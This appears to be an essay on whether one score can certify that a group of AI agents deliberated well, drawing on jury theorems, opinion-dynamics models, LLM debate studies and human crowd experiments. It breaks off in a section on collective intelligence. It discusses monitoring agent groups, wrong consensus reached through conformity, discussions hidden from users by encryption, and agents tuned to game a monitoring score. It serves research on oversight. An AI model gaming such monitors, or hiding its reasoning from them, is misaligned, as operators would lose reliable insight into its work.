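# Can a single score certify that a group of AI agents is deliberating well?

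## What certifying a discussion between AI agents would require

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one problem together. Each agent follows its own instructions and is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. In some groups, the agents split a job into parts. In others, they all answer the same question, compare answers and settle on one, which designers hope will catch mistakes a single model would miss.

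Companies already offer such groups to customers. The documentation for xAI's *Multi Agent*, last updated in November 2026, describes a service in which 4 or 16 agents discuss a query and a leader agent writes the answer. By default the user receives only the leader's output. On request the service also returns the other agents' work, but in encrypted form, so the user cannot read the discussion. In Microsoft's Model Council, a looser arrangement, GPT and Claude models each write a report on the same question, and a summary points out where they agree and diverge so that the user can choose "with higher confidence". The user may well take agreement between the reports as a reason to stop checking.

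Several researchers propose monitoring a group of AI agents with a single number, so that an operator could tell whether a discussion went well without reading it. The number might measure how much the agents agree, how much their views differ, or how close the group is to a tipping point between order and disorder. Whether such a number is enough depends on what happens in these discussions, what "well" means, and what the operator does with the result.

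### A discussion with three agents

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for multiple-choice medical questions that uses nine model calls per question. A model first names three specialist roles that suit the question. Three agents, one per role, each analyse the question separately and give an answer. A coordinator then summarises the three analyses in three to five sentences. Each agent reads this summary alongside its own analysis and keeps or changes its answer. A final call to the model takes the three revised positions and outputs one option as the group's answer.

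Suppose the first answers are B, B and D, and after the report all three agents answer B. The agreement rate, the share of agents that give the most common answer, has risen from two thirds to one (unanimity). The votes alone are not enough to tell why the third agent moved. It may have found a flaw in its own analysis, or it may have moved out of conformity, only because the others held B, whatever their reasons. If the right answer was D, the group has reached a wrong consensus, which is unanimous agreement on an incorrect answer.

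Other designs keep this basic structure but change its parts. The typical debate that *L-MAD* (2026) describes has no coordinator. Agents read one another's responses directly, update their own over several rounds and usually finish with a majority vote. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) uses models from different companies as its agents and has each one state in every debate round whether it changed its position and why, which leaves a better record than votes alone. The rule for reaching a final answer also varies, so the same discussion can yield different answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers consensus rules, several kinds of voting (in one, each agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers) and a neutral judge that writes a new answer from all the agents' reasoning. In its voting protocols, if the agents reach no decision before the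 rounds run out, the first agent's solution becomes the answer.

All of these count as deliberation in the broad sense that agents state positions and reasons, read one another's, and may revise before the group gives a joint answer. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) reserves the word for a stricter process with labelled moves such as "challenge" and a written record of dissent. The broad sense is more useful for judging scores because operators will want to score loosely structured discussions as well as formal ones. It excludes plain voting and Model Council, whose models never read each other's reports before they finish.

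### Three families of score

Agreement scores are the simplest. With three agents, the agreement rate can only be one third, two thirds, or one. An operator can compute it before the exchange, after it, or both, but only the score from before the exchange comes from agents that have not yet seen each other's work.

A diversity score measures how far the agents' answers, stances or texts differ from one another. An operator would watch for a low score as a warning that the group has agreed too early. When three agents' answers change from B, B, D to B, B, B, agreement reaches its maximum and the diversity of answers its minimum, so the same change is a success by an agreement score and a danger sign by a diversity score. Defenders of either score can fairly reply that timing matters, or that agents may share an answer and still differ in their reasoning, but both replies require knowing more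 than the one number.

The third family comes from physics. A critical point is the setting at which a system passes continuously from one collective phase to another. In iron, the standard example, the atomic magnets line up below a certain temperature and point in random directions above it. Close to that temperature, a small local disturbance can spread far. For agents, the ordered phase would be a group in which everyone copies everyone else, and the disordered phase would be a group in which no message has any effect. The hope is that good discussion happens near the boundary between the two.

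Researchers look for that boundary in a few ways. One is to track the size and duration of avalanches, which are bursts of activity set off by a single event. Another is to measure the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event triggers. At a ratio of 0.5, a simple cascade of messages dies out after about two messages on average, including the first. At 0.9 it runs to about ten, and a ratio of one is the critical point. A criticality index is a single number for how closely the group's activity matches the theoretical pattern at that point. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses another quantity, susceptibility, which peaks at the setting where consensus is most fragile. *World Model Science* (2026) applies the avalanche idea to errors that spread through the picture an agent keeps of a long task.

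All three families have practical advantages. Counting votes adds almost nothing to the cost of nine model calls, whereas having a person read the transcript is expensive. The score can be calculated without a correct answer for comparison, which is usually unavailable in live use. The system can also withhold an answer and call a person when the score falls below a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues use agreement this way and call it a deferral signal. Their system answers the questions that score highest and refers the rest to a clinician.

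### What "healthy" may mean

When a question has a correct answer, getting it right matters most in judging how well a group deliberated. But Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, points to a large class of questions, such as those in climate policy or medical ethics, on which no answer is objectively correct and people differ for legitimate reasons. On these questions, a group succeeds when its members share an understanding of how the considerations bear on the options. People can still disagree sharply about what to do when they share that understanding, and they can agree without it.

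A second meaning is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers a group gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. A group can easily have either good calibration or high accuracy without the other. For example, a group that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

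Certification would also require checking what happens to the evidence. A typical debate ends in a vote, which doesn't show which facts were lost during the discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) therefore measures whether facts survive separately from how far stances differ. It checks whether the facts the agents held at the start are still available anywhere in the group, and whether each agent has kept its own. The design of a protocol can cause facts to be lost. In the protocol of Nguyen and colleagues, each step passes on only the stated answer and the opening of an analysis, up to 500 characters. A decisive lab value in the sixth sentence may never reach the other agents, and the vote count would not show the omission. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) similarly distinguishes between agents whose beliefs converge and agents who cite the same evidence.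 Its moderator tracks both, along with the quality of the evidence and arguments.

Agents should also change their minds for the right reasons. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, ask that agents change position because an argument is valid, not because it is stated confidently or held by many agents, and that the group take up a correct minority view rather than silence it. A related goal is that no one agent hold all the influence. Prakash has the agents submit their first views privately, partly to limit dominance. Yet if one agent is much stronger than the rest, a group that defers to it may be right more often than a group that shares influence evenly, so this goal can conflict with the first goal.

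Conversely, a discussion can be fair and thorough but reach the wrong conclusion. Prakash acknowledges this and guarantees a fair and bounded process, "not truth or optimality". Anyone certifying a discussion has to say which of these properties the certificate covers.

### Certifying and screening

Certifying a discussion means declaring it sound based on its score, so that nobody checks it further. Screening uses the score only to rank discussions, so that people review the doubtful ones first. Doctors have made this distinction for decades. Evans, Chen and Britt (2021) write in *Understanding False Negative in Prenatal Testing* that "screening tests only adjust odds", while a diagnostic test is meant to give a definitive answer.

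Passing a monitor's check may only slightly change the odds that a discussion is sound. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 discussions are flawed, and the monitor passes 95% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones.

| | Sound | Flawed | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All discussions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Passed | 855 | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| Flagged | 45 | 20 | 65 | 30.8% |

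One discussion in ten was flawed before the monitor ran, and 8.6% of those that pass are still flawed. A pass therefore tells the operator almost nothing, even though the monitor correctly passes 95% of sound discussions. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, warns that high specificity, meaning that a test rarely raises a false alarm, is not enough to rule a condition out when the test comes back clear. Ruling it out requires high sensitivity, meaning that the test misses almost no real cases, and this monitor misses 80 out of 100 flawed discussions.

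The same monitor is somewhat useful for screening. A reviewer who reads the 65 flagged discussions finds 20 flawed ones, compared with six or seven in a random 65. The threshold for screening is also flexible. Evans and colleagues describe how doctors in Edinburgh set the cut-off for an early prenatal blood test based on how many high-risk patients the hospital could take on. Similarly, an operator with two reviewers could send them as many of the worst-scoring discussions as they have time to read. Certification doesn't allow this flexibility, because the threshold has to keep flawed discussions out of the passing group. To reduce their share of that group to 1% while still passing 95% of the sound discussions, the monitor would have to catch at least 92 of the 100 flawed ones.

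The reliability of a pass also depends on how common flawed discussions are. *Screening for Alcohol Problems* makes this point about negative results in general. If 300 of the 1,000 discussions were flawed, 26.5% of those that passed the same monitor would be flawed. If only 10 were flawed, the figure would fall below 1%, and the operator might credit the monitor for the low rate when the agents rarely produced flawed discussions in the first place.

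Researchers often measure how well a score separates good from bad with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen flawed discussion as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect ranking. The invented monitor puts 19% of such pairs in the right order and 4% in the wrong order, and ties on the other 77%, which gives 57.5. Ties matter for real scores as well, since three votes allow only three levels of agreement. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses AUROC to judge how well an estimate of risk picks out wrong final answers from groups of four agents. The estimator first has to learn from discussions whose answers are already marked right or wrong.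 Even a score that needs no correct answers in daily use has to be checked against them at some stage to show that it works.

AUROC measures how well a score ranks flawed discussions against sound ones, comparing them in pairs, so it suits screening. It is less useful for certifying, because it does not depend on how common flaws are and so cannot give the share of flawed discussions among those that pass. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* objects that patients do not arrive at clinics in pairs. The same is true of discussions, since the operator has a single answer and must decide whether to let it through.

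### Three tests for a score

A score that certifies discussions must first track their quality. Someone must decide in advance which kind of quality matters, assess it independently of the score, and show that flawed discussions seldom pass. A high AUROC helps, but the deciding measure is the share of passing discussions that are flawed. Flechtner's own test of deliberation shows how demanding the standard is. It combines the quality of the process, the outcome and the diversity of views, and a group that fails on any of the three cannot claim to deliberate. Flechtner does not treat passing all three as proof that a group deliberates.

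The link must also hold across tasks and models. A threshold that works for three copies of one model on exam questions may mean something different for three different models or for policy questions. Wu and colleagues limit their account of good debate to logic tasks with checkable answers, and Flechtner argues that skill on checkable problems gives no assurance of skill on contested ones.

Finally, the score has to remain valid when people optimise for it. Once designers tune prompts or train agents to raise the score, it may track the quality of deliberation less closely, which is known as the Goodhart effect. Screening requires less on all three counts. A score that ranks discussions only modestly well may still save reviewers a good deal of time if it is checked on the one task where the operator uses it and kept out of the agents' training.

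## What mathematical models of opinion and voting imply

A score computed only from the record of a discussion cannot show whether the agents reached the right answer. In the discussion where three agents' votes went from B, B, D to B, B, B, the record is the same whether the right answer was B or D. The agreement rate ends at one in both cases. Entropy, a common diversity score that measures how unpredictable a randomly picked agent's answer is, falls from 0.92 bits to zero in both. The avalanche sizes and the branching ratio are also the same, because each message set off the same replies. Even swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout a whole archive of discussions would not change any score computed from the records alone.

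Such scores still have some value. If the agents know the subject, they will seldom all settle on B when the answer is D, so their agreement is evidence for B. But that inference requires an assumption about how the agents' answers depend on the truth and on one another, which the score itself can't establish. The argument doesn't apply to a score that includes an outside check, such as whether a program passes its tests, because the check provides some information about which answers are correct.

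### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two options. According to *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, voters are competent if each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. They are independent if, whichever option is right, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

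Suppose three such voters are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so they are unanimous in 37% of cases, and a unanimous answer is right 92.7% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, no better than one voter alone. In this best case for agreement as a score, where both premises hold, the agreement rate separates answers that deserve a good deal of trust from answers that deserve much less.

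Now suppose the voters are right only 30% of the time, as they might be on questions where a misconception is common. They are again unanimous in 37% of cases, but only 7.3% of their unanimous answers are right. The two groups agree equally often, so an operator who sees only how often the voters agree cannot tell which group is which.

Losing independence does less damage per answer but is harder to notice, because the group agrees more often. If each voter is still right 70% of the time but everyone copies one voter in half of all cases, unanimity rises from 37% to 68.5%, while the accuracy of a unanimous answer falls from 92.7% to 76.1%.

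Voters can also lose their independence without copying anyone. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's premise requires the true state of the world to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that every juror saw. Suppose that evidence points the wrong way in 10% of cases, and each juror independently reads its direction correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is then right in 74% of cases. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards 90% but no higher, because adding jurors makes the jury more likely to read the evidence correctly but doesn't make the evidence any less misleading.

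AI agents are often in this position. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) studies three agents, all built on one GPT-5.5 model, that judge whether a claim follows from a fixed set of documents. It notes that their discussion cannot reveal a source that no agent received. Copies of one model also share whatever that model learned in training. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) describes a "basin" of familiar, high-probability continuations that a model tends to stay in, and argues that agreement among its samples "may be a property of the basin, not of the world". Asking the agents separately prevents them from copying each other but does not remove this shared source of error.

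Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) regard the jury theorem's assumption of voter independence as "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker result under premises they consider defensible: "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". In a later handbook chapter, they argue that the theorem's independence and competence assumptions conflict. To make jurors' votes independent, one would have to hold fixed everything that influences all of them, including the evidence. But if that evidence happens to mislead, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and the competence assumption fails. So a large group of agents may well be worth having, but an operator can't infer a fixed level of accuracy from its unanimity.

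### Models in which agents average

Condorcet's model assumes that voters don't talk to each other. The standard starting point for modeling a group that does talk is the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each agent holds a numerical opinion, such as an estimate or a probability, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including its own. In symbols, x(t+1) = W x(t), where x(t) lists the opinions at round t, and each row of the table W holds the weights that one agent gives to everyone's opinions, which add up to one.

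Suppose agent A starts at 40 and agent B at 80. A gives 0.9 of its weight to itself and 0.1 to B, while B gives 0.3 to A and 0.7 to itself. After one round they are at 44 and 68, so the gap has shrunk from 40 to 24. The gap is multiplied by 0.6 in every round, and after ten rounds it is about a quarter of a point, with both agents approaching 50.

The same thing happens in larger groups. A weighted average always lies within the range of the opinions being averaged, so the range cannot grow. If every agent's opinion can affect every other's, directly or through other agents, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion, the range shrinks to zero. The group ends at a weighted average of the initial opinions, and an agent's weight in that average is its influence. In the example, A has influence 0.75 and B has 0.25, which gives 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50. This calculation doesn't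 use the right answer, so the two agents would reach 50 at the same speed whether the right answer were 50, 80 or 1,000.

The model implies nothing about accuracy without a further assumption. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) assume that each agent starts with the truth plus independent noise. They prove that a growing society settles on the truth if and only if the most influential agent's share of the influence shrinks towards zero. Otherwise that agent's own error stays in the final answer, however many others join. One obstacle they identify is a prominent group that everyone else pays attention to. In an AI system, a coordinator whose summary every agent reads could hold such a position.

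A small group can fall short in the same way. Suppose one of ten agents has influence 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally. If all ten start with equally noisy opinions, the number of effective opinions is one divided by the sum of the squared influences, which is 1 / (0.25 + 9 × 0.0556²), or about 3.6. The group's answer is as noisy as a plain average of three or four agents. If the leader's influence stays at 0.5, even a group of a thousand has fewer than four effective opinions. Ten agents with equal influence would have ten. Both groups of ten finish in complete agreement, so the final agreement rate cannot distinguish them. An operator would need to know the influences, which for AI agents means measuring how far a change in one agent's message moves the others.

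Watching how fast the agents agree doesn't help either. Golub and Jackson find that whether agents converge to the truth is unrelated to how quickly they approach consensus. An earlier version, *Naïve Learning in Social Networks* (Jackson and Golub, 2007), characterises all the networks in which beliefs converge and gives separate conditions for convergence to the truth.

### Lasting disagreement and slow communication

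Real groups often fail to agree, and two well-known changes to the DeGroot model explain why. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen gave each agent an anchor, which is its own first opinion. The agent's next opinion is a mix of this anchor and the group's weighted average. Suppose two agents start at 40 and 80, give their own and each other's opinions equal weight in the average, and give the anchor half the weight in the mix. Their opinions settle at 50 and 70. The agents in the medical protocol of Nguyen and colleagues have something like an anchor, because they reread their own first analysis next to the coordinator's summary.

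In bounded-confidence models, which Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause did much to develop, agents ignore opinions that are too far from their own. If six agents start at 10, 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90, and each moves in every round to the average of the opinions within 15 points of its own, then after two rounds three are at 20 and three are at 80, and the two groups never influence each other again. If the limit is 60 points instead, all six reach 50 after two rounds.

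In both models, a diversity score taken at the end of the discussion reflects a setting of the agents, which is their stubbornness in the model with anchors and their tolerance for difference in the bounded-confidence model. High diversity may mean that the agents weighed the reasons and still disagree, or that none of them listened to the others. Hegselmann and Krause later studied groups in which some agents are also pulled directly towards the true value. Such groups can find the truth, but only because the modellers included it in the equation.

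The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who gather evidence and share it, and found that less connected groups took longer to agree but were right more often. His scientists choose between an established method with a known success rate and a new one whose rate they have to learn. Each uses whichever method currently looks better and shares the results with their neighbours in a network. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 60%. Ten trials of the new method will still produce four or fewer successes about one time in six. If everyone sees such an unlucky run at once, they may all go back to the old method, and nobody will collect the data that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network the results spread more slowly, so someone is more likely to keep testing the new method.

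This is compatible with Golub and Jackson's finding that speed has no bearing on truth, because their agents receive all their evidence at the start, while Zollman's agents decide what evidence to collect, and an early consensus stops them collecting more. So the Zollman effect should matter for AI agents that search, run code or carry out experiments between rounds, and much less for agents that argue over a fixed exam question. Even where it applies, the effect is not dependable. Later simulations by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found the benefit mainly on hard problems, with few agents, little data and two methods of nearly equal quality. An operator would need to know that a problem was of this type before treating slow agreement as a good sign.

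### Diversity and the error of a crowd

Defenders of diversity scores have an exact result on their side. Scott Page, a social scientist, made it widely known as the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average squared error − diversity

When a crowd's estimate is the plain average of its members' estimates, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance of their estimates from the crowd's. This identity holds for any set of numbers and doesn't assume that the members are independent or competent. If two agents estimate 40 and 60 and the truth is 50, each has a squared error of 100. Their diversity is also 100, so the crowd's error is zero. Among groups whose members have the same average squared error, the more diverse group always has the more accurate crowd estimate.

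The condition "equally accurate on average" is a problem because nobody can compute the average error without knowing the truth. A comparison of two pairs of agents illustrates this, with the truth again at 50.

| Estimates | Crowd's estimate | Average squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 and 80 | 60 | 500 | 400 | 100 |

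The second pair is far more diverse but no more accurate as a crowd, because its members are much less accurate individually and the extra diversity exactly offsets their extra error. If the truth were 60 instead, both crowds would be exactly right, and their diversity scores would still be 0 and 400.

The identity does support one inference from a diversity score alone. A squared error cannot be negative, so the average squared error must be at least as large as the diversity. If a question has one right answer, high diversity therefore proves that some agents are far from it. For example, agents that estimate 40 and 80 cannot both be close. An operator can use high diversity to flag discussions for a reviewer to read first, but cannot use low diversity to pass a discussion, since the agents may all be wrong by the same amount.

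### Does debate between AI agents improve their answers?

The models so far describe people or abstract agents. A recent dispute about language models concerns how an agent's chance of being right changes during a debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that under certain conditions the chance stays the same on average. In their model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. It then reads its own answer and those of its neighbours, and adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

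In an example with two possible answers and three identical agents that all see one another, each agent starts with a weight of 0.6 on the right answer and 0.4 on the wrong one. If all three answer correctly, the weights become 3.6 and 0.4, so each agent's belief in the right answer rises to 90%. If two answer correctly, it becomes 65%; if one does, 40%; and if none do, 15%. The average of these beliefs, weighted by the probability of each case, is 60%, the same as the starting belief. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, is called a martingale.

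The theorem requires an agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Choi and colleagues show that this condition holds when identical agents all read one another, but can fail when they are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbors. When non-identical agents all read one another, individual beliefs may drift, but a pooled belief of the whole group is still a martingale if the agents have equal total weights.

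Agreement can rise even under a martingale. In the example, the chance that all three agents give the same answer rises from 28% to 41.5% after one exchange, because they now share a history. The table compares the effect of one exchange under this rule and under a slightly different one, in which some answers add only half a point of weight.

| | An agent is right | All three agree | Right when all agree |
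|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | 60.0% | 28.0% | 77.1% |
| Every answer adds one | 60.0% | 41.5% | 71.0% |
| Wrong answers add only half | 68.4% | 44.4% | 85.4% |
| Right answers add only half | 51.2% | 38.0% | 53.4% |

Agreement rises under all three rules. Accuracy stays level, rises or falls, depending on how much weight right answers carry relative to wrong ones. An operator who sees unanimity rise from 28% to around 40% can therefore conclude that the agents influence one another, but can conclude almost nothing about whether that influence makes their answers more accurate.

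The example also shows why a vote can beat a debate even when debate does no harm on average. A majority vote on the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, but only 62.6% after a neutral exchange, because the votes are no longer independent. Choi and colleagues found a similar ordering in experiments with five agents on seven benchmarks. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a majority vote without debate was right on 76.9% of questions on average, and the best of the standard debate formats reached 73.8%. Modified debates that pulled agents towards the majority's answer reached about 76%. However, their theorem on voting assumes that the right answer is the one each agent is most likely to give. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, the same mathematics implies that adding agents makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

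Real debates follow the martingale only roughly. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the average accuracy of the Qwen agents hardly changed over five rounds, going from 79.0% to 78.7%. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. Agents built on Llama 3.1 improved on arithmetic, from 63.4% to 69.8% after one exchange. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents, but they show accuracy drifting in both directions under one protocol.

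*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from different premises. In its model, every task has a true concept, meaning the right way to understand it, and agents use Bayes' rule to infer the concept from one another's responses. The paper derives that accuracy rises in every round and that debate beats an initial majority vote, assuming that responses are independent once the concept is fixed and that at least one first response fits the true concept better than any rival concept.

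The derivation is not convincing as it stands. Bayes' rule multiplies the support from all responses, so one response that favours the true concept two to one cannot outweigh six that favour the same false concept two to one. The comparison with voting is also biased towards debate, because the proof treats the first vote as at most slightly more accurate than the average agent. If seven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87.4% of the time, so debate could raise the average agent's accuracy from 70% to 80% and still leave it below that of the first vote.

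The experiments in the same paper gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 77.8% to 81.8% over a majority vote on LLMBar, a test of judging which response follows an instruction better. It lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on a set of BIG-Bench questions from 81.8% to 74.0%. How the agents' answers changed during debate matters more for scoring. On JudgeBench, where seven agents compare pairs of answers, the number of correct agents varied widely across debates at first. Hu and colleagues found that by the second round, most debates had either all seven agents right or all seven wrong. The agreement rate is one in both cases, so it can't show whether the agents are right.

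*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) treats the two theories as compatible. It describes debate as neutral when the agents are symmetric and corrective when something breaks the symmetry, the simplest case being a correct first response. The first half seems right, but a correct first response is not enough to make debate corrective. In the three-agent example, at least one agent starts with the right answer in 93.6% of discussions, yet the average belief does not move when every answer counts the same. Debate is corrective when agents give the right answer more weight than its share of the votes.

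Several papers add a premise of this kind. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents state their confidence and weigh one another's answers by it. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises, provided that more confident answers are more often correct. The last two rows of the table show that when agents are more confident in wrong answers, the group moves away from the right one. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), each agent also privately critiques the debate so far, and beliefs drift towards the truth when training has aligned that critique with the right answers.

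The case for diversity in this literature is weaker. Zhu and colleagues also propose starting debates from a more varied set of answers. Their proof that this cannot hurt assumes that the chance of success does not fall as the number of distinct answers rises, which is most of what a defender of diversity would want to show. In their data, the correlation between the diversity of first answers and the gain from debate was 0.070 for one model and 0.019 for the other. Both figures are statistically significant with more than 26,000 observations, but a score so weakly correlated with the outcome would be of little use for judging a single discussion.

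*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise statement of the deciding condition. It treats checking as extra evidence, on top of the votes, that a group spreads over the candidate answers. The group's belief in the right answer rises if and only if that answer's share of the new evidence is larger than its share of the group's existing belief. If the agents put 60% of their belief on the right answer, the check has to put more than 60% of its weight there to raise that belief. A check that favours the right answer by 55 to 45 would lower this group's belief in it, even though the check is better than a coin toss.

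They also split the gain from debate over voting into parts that an operator with an answer key can count. Suppose a vote gets 80 of 100 questions right. On 10 of the others, some agent had the right answer but was outvoted, and on the last 10, no agent had it. If debate recovers four of the outvoted answers, finds one new answer and spoils five that the vote had right, the net gain is zero. The final agreement rate could be anything from low to perfect, because it does not record which answers debate recovered and which it spoiled.

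Whether the condition holds appears to depend on the model as well as the protocol. Zhao and colleagues used the same debate rules with two models and found no upward drift with Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain over voting with the newer Qwen3-4B. An operator who changes models would therefore have to measure the drift again on questions with known answers.

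## What studies of human groups found about single measures

Mathematical models don't establish how members of a real group respond to one another, but experiments with people can measure this. When the experimenters know the right answers, they can also check whether accuracy rises with a score. People in the first two experiments below exchanged only numbers, without reasons, so they did not fully deliberate, but this makes it easier to see how well agreement alone indicates accuracy.

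### Seeing other people's estimates

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for estimates close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, every member's earlier estimates, or nothing about the others' answers. Each group answered two questions under each of these three conditions.

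When students saw the others' estimates, their own estimates converged, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. Their confidence rose compared with students who saw nothing. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of estimates. In a group of 12, the truth is most central when six estimates lie below it and six above. The smaller of these two counts was about one lower when students had social information than when they had none. Judged by agreement or confidence alone, the group would have seemed to improve steadily, although its combined estimate stayed about as wrong as before.

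The individual students did improve, though. By Page's identity, if a crowd's error stays the same while its diversity falls, its members' average error must fall by the same amount. Convergence in this experiment was therefore a sign that the typical member had moved closer to the truth. That improvement has some value, but not to an operator who receives only the group's answer.

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) used larger groups and controlled whose answers each person saw. Participants estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people wearing hats, and could revise each answer twice. Each of the 13 trials had two networks of 40 people. In the decentralised network, everyone saw the average answer of four neighbours. In the other, a star network, one randomly chosen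 person was linked to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. Another 320 people revised their answers alone, which showed how much people improve just by thinking again.

In the decentralised networks, the error of the group's mean fell in 12 of the 13 trials. Becker (2018), in a thesis of the same name, reports that error fell by an average of 10% for the mean, 12% for the median and 23% for individual answers. Individual answers from people who revised alone improved by only 3%, and their group estimates did not change significantly. In the star networks, the error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

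The spread of the estimates shrank by 43% in the decentralised networks and by 42% in the star networks. A convergence score would therefore have been almost the same for both, although the decentralised networks improved fairly reliably and the star networks could improve or get worse.

The decentralised groups improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less. This pattern remained when Becker accounted for accurate people already being near their neighbours' average, with a correlation of 0.25 between a person's initial error and the size of their revision. As in the DeGroot model, revising less gave these people more influence on the result. Across 59 group estimates, the error of the mean fell more when this pattern was stronger (correlation −0.71). *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves more generally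 that influence improves a group's estimate when more accurate members carry relatively more weight, and worsens it when they carry less.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues studied too few people to detect a gain of this size, and supports this with simulations based on their data. This is plausible, since the group error in the Zurich experiment did decline slightly. Lorenz and colleagues explained the decline differently. Most students guessed too low, but a few guessed far too high. For the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre, the arithmetic mean of the first guesses was 2,644. The geometric mean, which huge values affect much less, was 132. Students who saw the arithmetic mean were drawn upwards, which happened to be the right direction on these questions.

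Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) gave a general account of this kind of accident in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 10,000. The plain average is 1,090. If one randomly chosen member gets half of all the influence, there is a nine in ten chance that this member guessed 100, and the group's estimate drops to 595. Otherwise it rises to 5,545. Concentrated influence usually helps this group because it reduces the weight of the 10,000 guess. If the guesses had been spread evenly around the truth, concentrated influence would mostly have added one person's error to an average that was already good.

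To test the idea, they reanalysed four published experiments with 2,885 people in 99 groups. For each task they calculated a number, R, measuring how much better a lopsided distribution with a long right tail fits the first estimates than a bell curve does. Groups with concentrated influence had the lower error after discussion when R was above one half, and groups with evenly spread influence did when it was below. The analysis simplifies by treating any interaction as concentrating influence to some extent, but the reversal is a good reason not to treat a single measure of network structure as good or bad in itself.

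R can be calculated without knowing the right answer, and similar tasks tend to produce similar distributions. An organisation could therefore estimate R from past tasks and use it to choose a suitable structure. But R gives only the odds for a type of task, and the organisation also has to know how influence is distributed in the group.

These results may not extend to questions with a few fixed options, the kind AI agents usually debate. Becker notes that confidence and accuracy seem to go together on such questions only when the majority is already right. If so, the people who hold firm on a misleading question are wrong, and discussion makes their error more common. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports an experiment consistent with this, in which a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer the question confidently but wrongly. An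 operator usually can't tell in advance which questions will mislead people this way.

Adding reasons to the exchange may also change the results. Becker's review of earlier work describes one experiment in which spoken discussion made estimates more accurate while written feedback did not, and another in which small groups that talked did better than large groups of independent people. These findings favour discussion as a method, but they don't provide a score that separates good discussions from bad ones.

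### One factor for a group's general ability

The best case for a single number comes from research on how well the same group does at many different tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise that tendency with a single "factor" called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) used the same method to test whether groups also show this tendency.

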